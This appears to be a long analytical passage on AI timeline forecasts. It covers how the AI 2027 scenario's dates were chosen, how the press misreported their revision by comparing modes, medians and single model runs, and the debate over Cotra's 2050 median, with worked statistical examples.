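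Eliezer Yudkowsky disliked the title because he thought it would attract attention in 2025 but lose credibility in 2027, hurting others who were making the same case. He said he had kept quiet because he expected a complaint to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch. Another participant in that discussion thought the title would matter little. He or she argued that if AI in late 2027 is so impressive that nobody still sees it as an ordinary technology, no one will mind that the date was slightly off, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped. This argument is persuasive for those two extremes, but less so for a 2027 with very capable AI and no superintelligence, when both sides could claim that the title proved them right.

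### The delays that a step-by-step story leaves out

A reader who accepts the modal year as a title might still ask whether the story has the timing of a modal forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote it by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", starting from the present and writing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded the result and started again, many times.

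Harms argued that this method places a story's events too early because it produces the planning fallacy, which is estimating a project from its steps and forgetting what goes wrong between them. His examples of what could go wrong were a heavy tariff on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a scandal around an important chief executive and a sudden harsh regulation. Each is unlikely, so a story built from likely steps leaves them all out, but it would be strange if nothing of the sort happened. Surprises can also speed AI up, but a breakthrough in hardware cannot speed it up as much as a war or a firm ban can delay it. He concluded that humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the most likely single narrative, while the median narrative is set in about 2030 or 2031.

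Lifland described the same problem in the interview. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extremely strange event, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. But the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. The team tried to avoid this problem by including some surprises, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few, but each surprise gives critics a detail that almost certainly won't come true.

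A story that gives every stage its most likely length can finish much earlier than the most likely end date of the whole process. For example, a story might have eight stages in a row, each with a lognormally distributed length, a median of four months and a sigma of 0.7. The most likely length of each stage is about two and a half months, so a story that uses that length for every stage lasts less than 20 months. If the stages vary independently, the most likely total is about three years, and the chance of finishing in under 20 months is below 1%.

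That result depends on the stages being independent. If whatever slows one stage slows all the others equally, the most likely total is the story's 20 months, and the chance of finishing at least that fast is 24%. The authors' forecasts fall between these two cases. In their model, Lifland and Jurkovic assume that an AI which crosses one gap quickly will tend to cross the others quickly. Lifland expects the same link between the time needed to automate coding and the time from there to superintelligence, since both depend on how much computing power and research each advance takes. This link weakens Harms's objection for technical progress, but not for wars, tariffs and regulations, whose timing doesn't follow the pace of AI research.

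When others objected that a chain of most likely steps does not give the most likely date, Lifland replied that by "mode" he meant only the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive, which comes from the models' simulations and not from the story. On that reading, the simulations independently support the title's year for that one milestone, while the pace of the later chapters depends more on the authors' judgement. The project's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 because the team feels that this is the last point in the story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction.

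Harms expected people to look back on the scenario and call it too fast, because some unlikely event it left out would have happened. He saw no way to avoid this, since most readers are not used to thinking about forecasts, and he wished the authors had predicted the backlash somewhere more visible than a footnote.

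## How the 2027 date was reported and "delayed", April 2025 to January 2026

New Intelligence Era, a technology outlet that publishes on WeChat, ran one of the first Chinese articles about *AI 2027* less than a day after the scenario's launch on 3 April 2025. The article presented the scenario as a doomsday timeline, and its headline ended, in translation, "ASI Takes Over the World in 2027, Humans Become NPCs". ASI is artificial superintelligence, and NPCs are the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance and The Paper, two large Chinese news sites, ran the same article.

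That headline is a flat prediction that goes further than the story. The AIs take over in only one of its two endings, where they kill nearly everyone in 2030. The article reduced the plot to a list of dated events, including AGI in July 2027 and only a few months of human control left by December. It gave no probabilities for these events, though it ended with critics who found the scenario unscientific.

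Other Chinese titles that week were less definite. Yumiok, a small website, wrote "AI May Fully Surpass Humans by 2027". The blogger Liu Pangpang asked on Tencent News "Will AGI Take Over the World in 2027?" and called the scenario scaremongering, though worth reading. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, was titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It retold the plot more faithfully than most, with both endings, and had 24 views two weeks later. The busiest discussion, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, was about a former OpenAI researcher's "AI 2027 predictions" and had about 155,000 views. Liu Wei, a personal blogger, was unusual in comparing 2027 with the later dates from Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers.

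In English, Fortune (2025) mentioned Kokotajlo and Alexander in an article about Google's statement that AGI is "plausible" by 2030. It called this timeline slightly longer than those of other leading labs, and cited Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who expected AI to be better than people at almost everything within two to three years. But someone who finds AGI plausible by 2030 may expect it much later, so we can't tell much about who is more cautious by comparing Google's date with Amodei's.

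Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, introduced Kokotajlo to his listeners as "herald of the apocalypse". He said the forecast suggested that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The word "may" is accurate, but it could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

AI 2027 had encouraged people to read its story as a prediction. Its foreword called the scenario "one of many possible futures", but also said that the goal was predictive accuracy. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander introduced it with Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the years up to 2026 and wrote "He got it all right", before listing some exceptions. Readers who have just heard that the lead author's last dated story came true will probably check the next one against the calendar. One Zhihu user gave Kokotajlo's record as a reason to take the new dates seriously.

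### The models move to 2029 and 2030

On 7 May 2025, five weeks after the launch, Lifland revised both of his forecasting models in response to feedback. The table published by Lifland and Jurkovic now shows the old and new results for the superhuman coder together:

| Lifland's model | April median (80% interval) | May median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2029 (2026 to 2052) |
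| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to 2095) |

Lifland wrote that the changes lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly". That description fits the medians better than the upper ends of the intervals. In the time-horizon model, the median moved only a year and a half, while the upper end moved 13 years.

The revision covered only Lifland's versions of the models, not Jurkovic's or FutureSearch's, and the all-things-considered forecasts stayed as they were in April. Lifland changed the page before Kokotajlo had reviewed the update, and he did not announce the change, so anyone who had read the forecast at launch had no particular reason to look again. He later apologised for not announcing it.

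In June, the critic who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 models. Among other points, titotal noted that the authors had widely shared a graph that did not show a typical run of their model, which Lifland conceded. People who used the graph to check whether AI was on course for 2027 were therefore comparing new results with a path the model did not typically produce.

titotal also remarked that the revised model gave dates years later than the story anyway. Lifland replied that the medians were indeed 2029 and 2030, but that the models still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Both statements are correct and describe the same distributions. titotal's makes 2027 sound abandoned, and Lifland's makes it sound alive.

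### "Around 2030" and a note in the foreword

The two forecasters kept revising their own medians for AGI during the rest of the year, as the history compiled by the AI Futures Project shows:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

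Lifland attributes the July change in his forecast to corrections in the models and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools were making some programmers slower. Kokotajlo changed his forecast in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher with published timelines. Lifland's November figure came from early results of a new model the project was building.

In November Kokotajlo agreed on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". He wrote that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

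On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer", a phrase that links to a general explanation of right-skewed histograms.

The note gives the right statistic, but it came seven and a half months after the launch, in parentheses, several paragraphs below the description of the scenario as its authors' "best guess". The foreword gave only the mode, and a reader would also have needed the medians (2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland) to compare the old forecast with a later one.

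### A new model at the end of December

*AI Futures Model* (2025) presented the AI Futures Project's new model at the end of December. Like one of the April models, it starts with METR's measurements of how long a coding task an AI can handle, and estimates when those tasks will be long enough for AI to replace a company's whole coding staff. The project now used this milestone, the automated coder, as its main one, because an automated coder doesn't have to be as fast or cheap as a superhuman coder.

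The model then adjusts the trend in three ways. Growth in computing power, investment and staff may slow, which would slow the trend. AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, which would accelerate it. The doublings may also get easier as tasks get longer, since an AI that can manage a one-year project may need little more ability to manage a two-year one. For the stage after coding, the model estimates how soon AI could choose research directions as well as the best human researcher, and how fast such a system would then improve itself until it reached superintelligence.

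Thousands of runs of the model with Lifland's settings produced a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. His own median was mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He had added time because the April models had turned out to contain errors and he expected this one to have unknown faults too. Kokotajlo kept the median from his version of the model but widened the spread. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050.

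The announcement said that the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old ones. For the time-horizon model, the project broke down a five-year difference:

| Change | Makes the date later by about |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding fully | 2 years |
| New estimates of settings, mostly about the task-length trend | 1 year |
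| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | 1 year |

The first row corrects a mistake in the April model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled software researchers' productivity, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In practice each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the speedup fades. Part of the rest of the change came from fixing a bug in how the April model filled in the years between the present and the superhuman coder.

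Only about 0.6 years of the five-year gap between the two models came from slower AI progress. The length of task that AIs could do with 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the April settings predicted. Kokotajlo thought events were running behind the story, but most of the gap came from corrections to the forecast, and the authors wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. The main support for a news story about AI slowing down would therefore have been the 0.6 years.

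In the same post, Kokotajlo wrote that his intuitive picture of the next few years was much the same sequence of events as in *AI 2027*, perhaps taking "a year or two longer". He added that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and expected to move his dates earlier within one to three months.

### The January articles

In early January 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that the authors had delayed their date for the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Irish Examiner reprinted the article in full as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the revision of a "doom timeline". The Daily Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left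 until terrifying end of humanity". In the business magazine Inc, Sheridan (2026) began *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The Washington Post also covered the new forecast.

All of the reports were right that the dates had moved later, as Kokotajlo had written in November. But both newspapers quoted here linked his November post to the December model, and The Independent presented it as his explanation of the new revision. By November his median was already "around 2030" and Lifland's was 2035, so almost all of the movement happened before the project published the model.

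Later in January the AI Futures Project published its correction, which sorts the errors into three kinds and names the outlets responsible for each:

| Outlet | Implied that the authors were confident in 2027 | Compared the old modal year with a new median or a run on median settings | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | yes | yes | yes |
| Daily Mirror | yes | yes | yes |
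| Inc | yes | | |
| The Independent | | yes | yes |
| Washington Post | | yes | yes |

### Confidence in 2027

The authors wrote that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's record supports this. His median was 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so even when his forecast was earliest, he gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by around then. By the time the scenario came out, he gave it a lower chance.

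Inc's version has the least to do with the scenario, in which nothing destroys humanity in April 2027, although the project's role-playing game begins that month. The date may come from a misreading of the Guardian, whose opening paragraphs say that Kokotajlo started a debate "in April by releasing AI 2027". Sheridan may have been working from the Guardian's article, since hers has the same remarks from Gary Marcus, a New York University neuroscientist, and Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist.

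The charge is less fair to the Guardian. Its article says that the team named 2027 as the year of fully autonomous coding, but adds that this was a "most likely" guess and that some team members had longer timelines. That is close to AI 2027's own note from November. The word "some" is wrong, though, because Kokotajlo's own median was also later than 2027 at publication. The article quotes him saying so ("Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published"), but only near the end, long after an opening sentence that says he is rolling back his prediction. A careful reader could have noticed that the quotation did not fit the story around it.

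The Guardian and The Independent also pointed out that the new forecast has no date for the destruction of humanity, which makes it sound as if the authors had withdrawn one. The April forecast had estimated when AI could take over coding, and the deaths in mid-2030 happened in one ending of the story.

### A most likely year beside a run on median settings

The Guardian wrote that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and The Independent made the same comparison. The 2027 date was a mode, or most likely year, while the later date came from the model's website, which displayed a single run with every setting at its median value. The two can differ by years for the same forecaster on the same day, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the forecasters changed their minds.

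A run on median settings also differs from the median of the model's runs. Suppose a milestone needs two stages, one after the other, starting in January 2026, and each stage is equally likely to take one, two or five years. The median length of each stage is two years, so a run on median settings takes four years and ends in January 2030. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10 years. The median is six years, which gives an arrival date of January 2032. It is longer than four years because at least one stage takes five years in five of the nine combinations.

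If two stages run at the same time and only one has to finish, the error is in the opposite direction. With the same three possible lengths, the run on median settings takes two years, but at least one stage takes only a year in five of the nine combinations, so the median wait is one year.

Either-or assumptions can also make a single run with median settings differ from the median of all runs. The April time-horizon model split most of its probability between doublings that keep the same pace and doublings that get quicker. There is no median between the two, so whoever runs the model once has to pick one. With Lifland's other settings at their medians, the AI Futures Project gives January 2027 for the superhuman coder if the doublings get quicker and September 2028 if they don't. The median over all the April runs was August 2027.

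The gap is larger for the new model. The January articles gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. But Lifland explained that his own median for AGI, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, which puts the model's median for AGI around the middle of 2036. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than AGI and cannot arrive before it, so the model's median for superintelligence with Lifland's settings must be 2036 or later, at least two years after the date on the website.

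Comparing a new run with an old mode made the change look bigger than it was, but using a single run in place of the median made the new model seem to predict faster progress than it did. So the reporters' mistake did not consistently exaggerate the delay.

### Whose forecast was 2034?

The website's default display used Lifland's settings. The Guardian attributed the date to "the new forecast", but its article was about Kokotajlo, so readers would naturally take the date as his. Sheridan explicitly attributed it to him, writing that Kokotajlo "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". By that standard, Inc also belongs in the last column of the project's list, but the authors did not put it there.

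Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed by about four years on the median for AGI, so the choice of settings mattered a great deal. The 2034 date came three years after Kokotajlo's median for AGI and a year before Lifland's, and neither had offered it as his own date for superintelligence in the forecasts they explained in the post. The authors pointed out that the top left corner of the page showed whose settings it was using, but a visitor who only wanted the date could easily miss this.

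### The shift, like for like

A fair comparison uses the same person, the same milestone and the same statistic at both dates. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so "2028" means July 2028 in the calculations below.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland, median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
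| As reported in January | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The reported move is twice as large as Lifland's and nearly three times as large as Kokotajlo's. It also starts and ends at different milestones. In the Guardian and The Independent, 2027 was mainly the year of autonomous coding and 2034 was the year of superintelligence, so some of the gap would exist even if nobody had changed a forecast.

Superintelligence also arrives in 2027 in the scenario, so 2027 and 2034 can be read as dates for the same event, but they were produced in different ways. The 2027 date follows from the pace of a story written around the most likely year, while the 2034 date comes from a single run of a model with another author's settings. Part of the seven-year difference does reflect a real change, because getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence usually takes longer in the new model. It gave a 38%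 chance that this stretch would be as short as the median in the April model.

The modal year moved least. The foreword note gives 2027 as the authors' mode for April 2025, and the distribution for Kokotajlo that Toby Ord described in early 2026 peaked in 2028, so by this measure the delay was about one year. The mode shouldn't replace the medians, since it can stay the same while much of the probability moves into the tail, but a headline that used the old mode as its starting point should also have given the new one.

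The coding forecasts also shifted modestly. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and mid-2032 for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to late 2029. Because the automated coder is the easier milestone, the shifts would be somewhat larger if both forecasts used the same milestone, perhaps three years for Lifland.

The passage of time explains hardly any of this. In the invented forecast at the beginning, which has the same median as Kokotajlo's in April 2025, if nine months pass without arrival, the median moves back by about three weeks.

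The estimate above, made from Lifland's published interval, puts his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 28%. A lognormal curve through the 10% and 50% dates of his new forecast gives about 15% for the automated coder. His probability that coding would be automated by then had therefore roughly halved, which is more useful to a reader preparing for 2027 than either year in the headlines. Readers of the phrase "as opposed to 2027" could miss that he still gave it about a one-in-seven chance.

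### Copies of copies

Other outlets repeated the comparison within days. On 7 January TechCentral.ie wrote that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and that this moved superintelligence to 2034. It also wrote that humanity might be wiped out in the scenario in the mid-2030s, while the Guardian had given a date several years earlier, "by mid-2030".

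eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), published the same day, had the subheading "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The title turns a revised forecast into a report about the world, as though slower progress had been the main finding. Capacity, which covers the telecoms industry, relied on "reporting from multiple outlets" and wrote that the scenario had positioned 2027 as a "central estimate". In ordinary use a central estimate is a median or a mean. None of the authors whose medians are on record had 2027 as a median when the scenario came out, so the phrase states as fact the misreading that the November note had tried to prevent.

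Several reports agreed on 2027, the early 2030s and 2034, but this was weak evidence because at least some of them drew on one another. The Independent reported "about a three-year delay" and, in the same sentence, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which it had earlier placed in 2027. Those dates are seven years apart, so the two figures could not both describe the same delay.

### What the authors changed

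The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison of modes with medians wrong "but tricky", since the project "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". The most visible number in April was the mode, in the title, and in December it was the result of the run on median settings, on the website's front page, so a reporter who compared the two was bound to make an invalid comparison. To find the old medians, reporters had to look in the supplement for Lifland's and in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten for Kokotajlo's.

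The December announcement did not make the forecast changes easier to follow, because it described a three-to-five-year shift in "our median" for full coding automation. That figure came from models run with Lifland's settings. Lifland's own all-things-considered median for the coding milestone had moved about two years, and Kokotajlo's had moved less. The project added that, judging by the feedback it had received, people other than the reporters had trouble following how its views had changed.

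The foreword already had a paragraph explaining the mode. The correction changed the website's default settings to those of Kokotajlo, whose name most reporters attach to the forecast. It put the modal year, the median date and the run on median settings in separate columns, and separated each author's all-things-considered forecast from the model outputs. It also added a history of the two men's AGI medians back to 2018.

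The new columns clear up the confusion over statistics for anyone who reads that far. Changing the default settings helps only with attribution. If the page still leads with one run on median settings, that run's date can be years away from Kokotajlo's median, and a reporter can name the right forecaster and still confuse the two dates.

A commenter on the correction suggested using "words of estimative probability", a term from intelligence analysis for a fixed vocabulary in which expressions such as "likely" have agreed numerical meanings. This might have helped with Douthat's "may" or the foreword's "best guess". It would have done little in January, when the problem was the years rather than the words for probability. The Guardian used the phrase "most likely 2027", which was accurate in April.

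Commenting on the December announcement, a partner at a European venture fund raised the opposite worry. She wanted to spread the project's work, but many well-educated friends she sent it to gave up at once because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms. She thought the *AI 2027* story had reached more people, though still only a small part of those who should know about it. A page with three statistics for each of several milestones and two forecasters is the right response to the January articles, but readers like her friends tend to give up on such pages.

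The project wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. Another reader advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors, and offered to introduce the authors to people who had handled similar cases.

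## The 2050 median judged in hindsight, December 2025 to February 2026

A dispute over whether the 2050 median had been decades too late began shortly before newspapers reported that the date in *AI 2027* had been pushed back. On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, he set out an opinion he had been giving in private and asked people to refute it.

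He claimed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more widely, above all at Oxford, had overestimated how long AI would take and underestimated the chance of disaster. He wrote that these beliefs had controlled funding, and that their holders had promoted them in public at the expense of saner ones. The 2050 median was his main evidence on dates. As late as 2020, the funder's position seemed to centre on Cotra's report, and leaders who disagreed with it mostly expected AI even later. He recalled staff telling him in person that the report was representative, and that his own institute should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly that view.

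Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial money, or that the funder had put its reputation behind such views. Tolerating dissent in discussions would not count, and neither would publicly conceding that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared that concession to an expert in an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of going down as early as next week. He knew the forecast gave some probability to early dates, but thought it was far too small and that stating it so calmly did harm.

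### The report and its author

Yudkowsky's summary gets the report's median right but calls the milestone AGI instead of transformative AI. It also leaves out how far Cotra's answer moved with her own settings. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the conservative and aggressive versions that she gave beside her best guess:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
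| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Her personal forecast was close to the report's best guess, so in 2020 it made little difference whether a critic quoted the report or its author. The distinction began to matter in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when she moved her median to 2040, well under Yudkowsky's 30 years. But he had ruled out forum posts by mid-level employees as evidence about the organisation, and her update was a forum post. In a later dialogue, *AI Timelines*, her median for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, compared with four years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI.

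### What Open Philanthropy acted on

Several people who had worked with Open Philanthropy replied under the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One, a former researcher at an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, largely accepted the post's description. If he had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, he would say a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, though that threw away "tons of detail". He doubted that these beliefs changed many grants for technical research, because people who fund such work prefer to plan for early arrival anyway, since they have the most influence in those cases.

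The best evidence for this reply is a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave his reasons for making AI a priority at Open Philanthropy. As another commenter quoted it, he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%, and wrote that without this belief he would not have ranked the cause so highly. The 2050 median cannot explain a decision the foundation made four years before Cotra published it. Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, also said he had spent significant time in those years asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years were left.

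Other evidence suggests the middle of the distribution mattered too. In *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra (2021) agreed with Kokotajlo that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was a big deal and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She said staff were working on projects that could convince them of much earlier dates. A year later, a post on Astral Codex Ten predicted that her report would affect millions of dollars in funding.

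The foundation also published other forecasts. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson, based on how long other research goals had taken, gave only an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His 2023 model, which let AI speed up its own development, gave much earlier dates than Cotra's. It appeared two months after ChatGPT, which could suggest that the foundation had held it back until early dates became respectable. An engineer on the project replied that the basic model and argument had existed since at least December 2021, and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out.

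Yudkowsky did not think this hedging met his test. He thought that funders who say AI is probably decades away, but that they will pay for some papers just in case, get papers that do more harm than good. He expected researchers to know what their funder wanted to hear. The former grantee, however, remembered being frustrated that staff refused to tell him their views because they did not want grantees to adopt them.

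Nobody in the thread produced a record of grants made or refused because of a date. The closest was a grant report on Yudkowsky's institute. According to the report, the foundation could have justified any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure partly for the signal it sent. That reason concerns reputation, so it is poor evidence about timelines. The evidence people did offer suggests that the foundation acted on the early part of its distribution when it chose AI as a cause. Whether that counts as giving power to the view that AI would come early depends on whether a funder must hold that view or only prepare for it being right.

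Karnofsky argued that a good decision does not need an exact prediction. A trader, for example, has to know whether to buy or sell and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full probability distribution for the future price. He thought doing what people who predicted the earliest dates wanted would often have been worse, because they tended to favour alignment research over policy and to measure success by money spent.

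He conceded more on the forecast, allowing that his earlier dates might count as bad ones. He now gave transformative AI a better than even chance of arriving by about 2031. In 2021 he had also published the range of opinions he could understand. He could sympathise with someone who gave a 40–50% chance of arrival by 2036, but would have had a hard time following anyone above 50%. His new forecast lies above that range, which is a more serious miss than a wrong median because the range was supposed to cover reasonable disagreement.

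The charge against Oxford held up less well. Toby Ord looked up a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, seventeen years after the exercise. Ord thought the dates had held up well, but he published them only in reply to Yudkowsky, so they could not have influenced anyone outside the exercise. Such secrecy may have been common, in which case the year given in public was later than the years people believed in private. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took early dates seriously but would not say so openly, because they feared attracting people to AI who would ignore the risk.

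### Growth of 20–30% a year

Matthew Barnett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the forecast had not failed. The report's milestone is software that could raise world growth to 20–30% a year. Cotra herself called this a very extreme standard, since most economists doubt that even 6% is possible this century. Barnett's own median for the milestone was about 2045, and he still thought 2050 was reasonable.

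He is right that nothing has refuted the date. But the definition helps the defence less than it seems to, because the milestone depends on what the software would do if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Slow adoption might keep measured growth low for years, but it does not postpone the milestone.

Cotra's 2022 update is a harder test of the defence of the 2050 median, because she lowered the bar to automated machine learning research, expecting the old milestone to follow soon after. If she was right, the strict definition adds only a few years, and someone who now expects automated research around 2030 should expect the growth milestone well before 2050. Barnett's position needs a long gap between the two events. That could happen if factories, energy and experiments hold the economy back after research has sped up, but it would mean that Cotra's main reason for moving to 2040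 was mistaken.

### Critics who name no date

Another commenter compared Yudkowsky's timelines with Cotra's. Yudkowsky had never published a forecast, so the commenter pieced one together. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which the commenter read as a median of late 2028. For Cotra, the commenter guessed that a 2050 median for transformative AI meant about 2056 for AI able to kill all humans and run the economy alone. Yudkowsky would have done better if such a system arrived before 2037, and Cotra if it arrived later. The commenter put the chance of arrival by 2037 at 55%, and so judged Yudkowsky to be very slightly ahead.

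The commenter did not derive 2037, but it is about right. If both forecasts are lognormal curves that start in 2020 and have the same sigma, with medians nine and 36 years later, they give equal probability to 2038, which is 18 years (the square root of 9 × 36) after the start.

Yudkowsky answered that a person can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things. He said his position in 2021 had been that nobody knew, that Cotra's premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. The commenter objected that calling people foolish for believing in a 2050 date implies considerable confidence that AI will come much sooner.

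Refusing to name a date makes a critic harder to prove wrong. Someone who says only "too late" is correct if AI arrives in 2030 and also if it arrives in 2048, when the 2050 median would look excellent. Cotra could be wrong in either direction, and by a measurable amount. But Yudkowsky's main claim was that the method could not support a date, which can be true without a rival date. Kokotajlo gave that claim some support when he recalled adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020 until it suited his own estimates, which produced a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central role.

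### The inputs five years later

Researchers have since measured several of the trends that the inputs describe, so whether those inputs were matters of taste is now partly an empirical question. Scott Alexander reviewed them on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with data and projections from Epoch AI.

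Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices but did not account for training runs getting longer. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency improved by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%, or a tripling each year. Altogether, Alexander writes, they expected the effective computation behind the best models to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 imply even slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year.

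Alexander explains that measured rates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains. They found a gain of 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had not assumed a slower rate.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its median for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The hand calculation used earlier for Cotra's report gives the same year. The budget and prices in 2025 are the same, but algorithms now improve threefold a year from 2020, and everything together grows 10.7-fold a year after 2025. The last column adds the ceilings that Cotra set on algorithmic progress, which allow a hundredfold total gain for the smallest anchors, a thousandfold for the medium horizon and more for the largest:

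| Anchor | Cotra's rates | Epoch's rates | Epoch's rates with Cotra's ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | by 2025 | by 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2037 | 2042 |

The median is still the year of the medium horizon anchor, 2030 without the ceilings and 2034 with them. The later dates in both corrected columns are probably too early, since spending would reach Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP in the early 2030s. The ceilings also fit the new rate badly, because a threefold gain every year since 2020 uses up a thousandfold allowance during 2026.

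Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. Moving 20 points of weight from the medium to the long horizon used to shift the hand calculation's median by ten years, but at Epoch's rates the shift is three years. This supports Alexander's view that the argument over biology, which took up most of the early criticism, mattered less than the rate of algorithmic progress, though it doesn't show that the anchors are the right size.

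In his review, Alexander mostly judges the median. He calls the headline prediction a timeline "centered around the 2050s" and says the conclusion came out twenty years too late. He mentions the distribution once, noting that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. That is the more telling criticism, because the model's 8% by 2030 is far below 50%. But he also says that current opinion runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the 2020 model put 47% of its probability before 2050, so on that measure its forecast and current opinion overlap a good deal.

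He also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on why the forecast gave too little probability to early dates. The model treated the size of each anchor as uncertain but entered trends such as algorithmic progress as single values, so its range of outcomes left out the uncertainty in those trends. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range that included a threefold gain, her 80% interval would have started before 2031, even with the same median.

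Alexander counts 2030 as a success because it "matches the current vibes", which are themselves a forecast. He also helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of those vibes. The measured growth rates are stronger evidence than the agreement between a corrected model and current opinion, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth.

### What one arrival could settle

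Suppose transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, arrives in 2034. She had given 15% to arrival by 2036, and things with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so the event would not prove her forecast wrong. It would favour people who had given it a higher probability. How much depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The table compares four forecasts from 2020 with a rival who gave an even chance by 2036:

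| Forecast in 2020 | Chance by 2036 | Arrival by 2036 favours the rival by | No arrival by 2036 favours the forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative settings | 2% | 25 times | 2.0 times |
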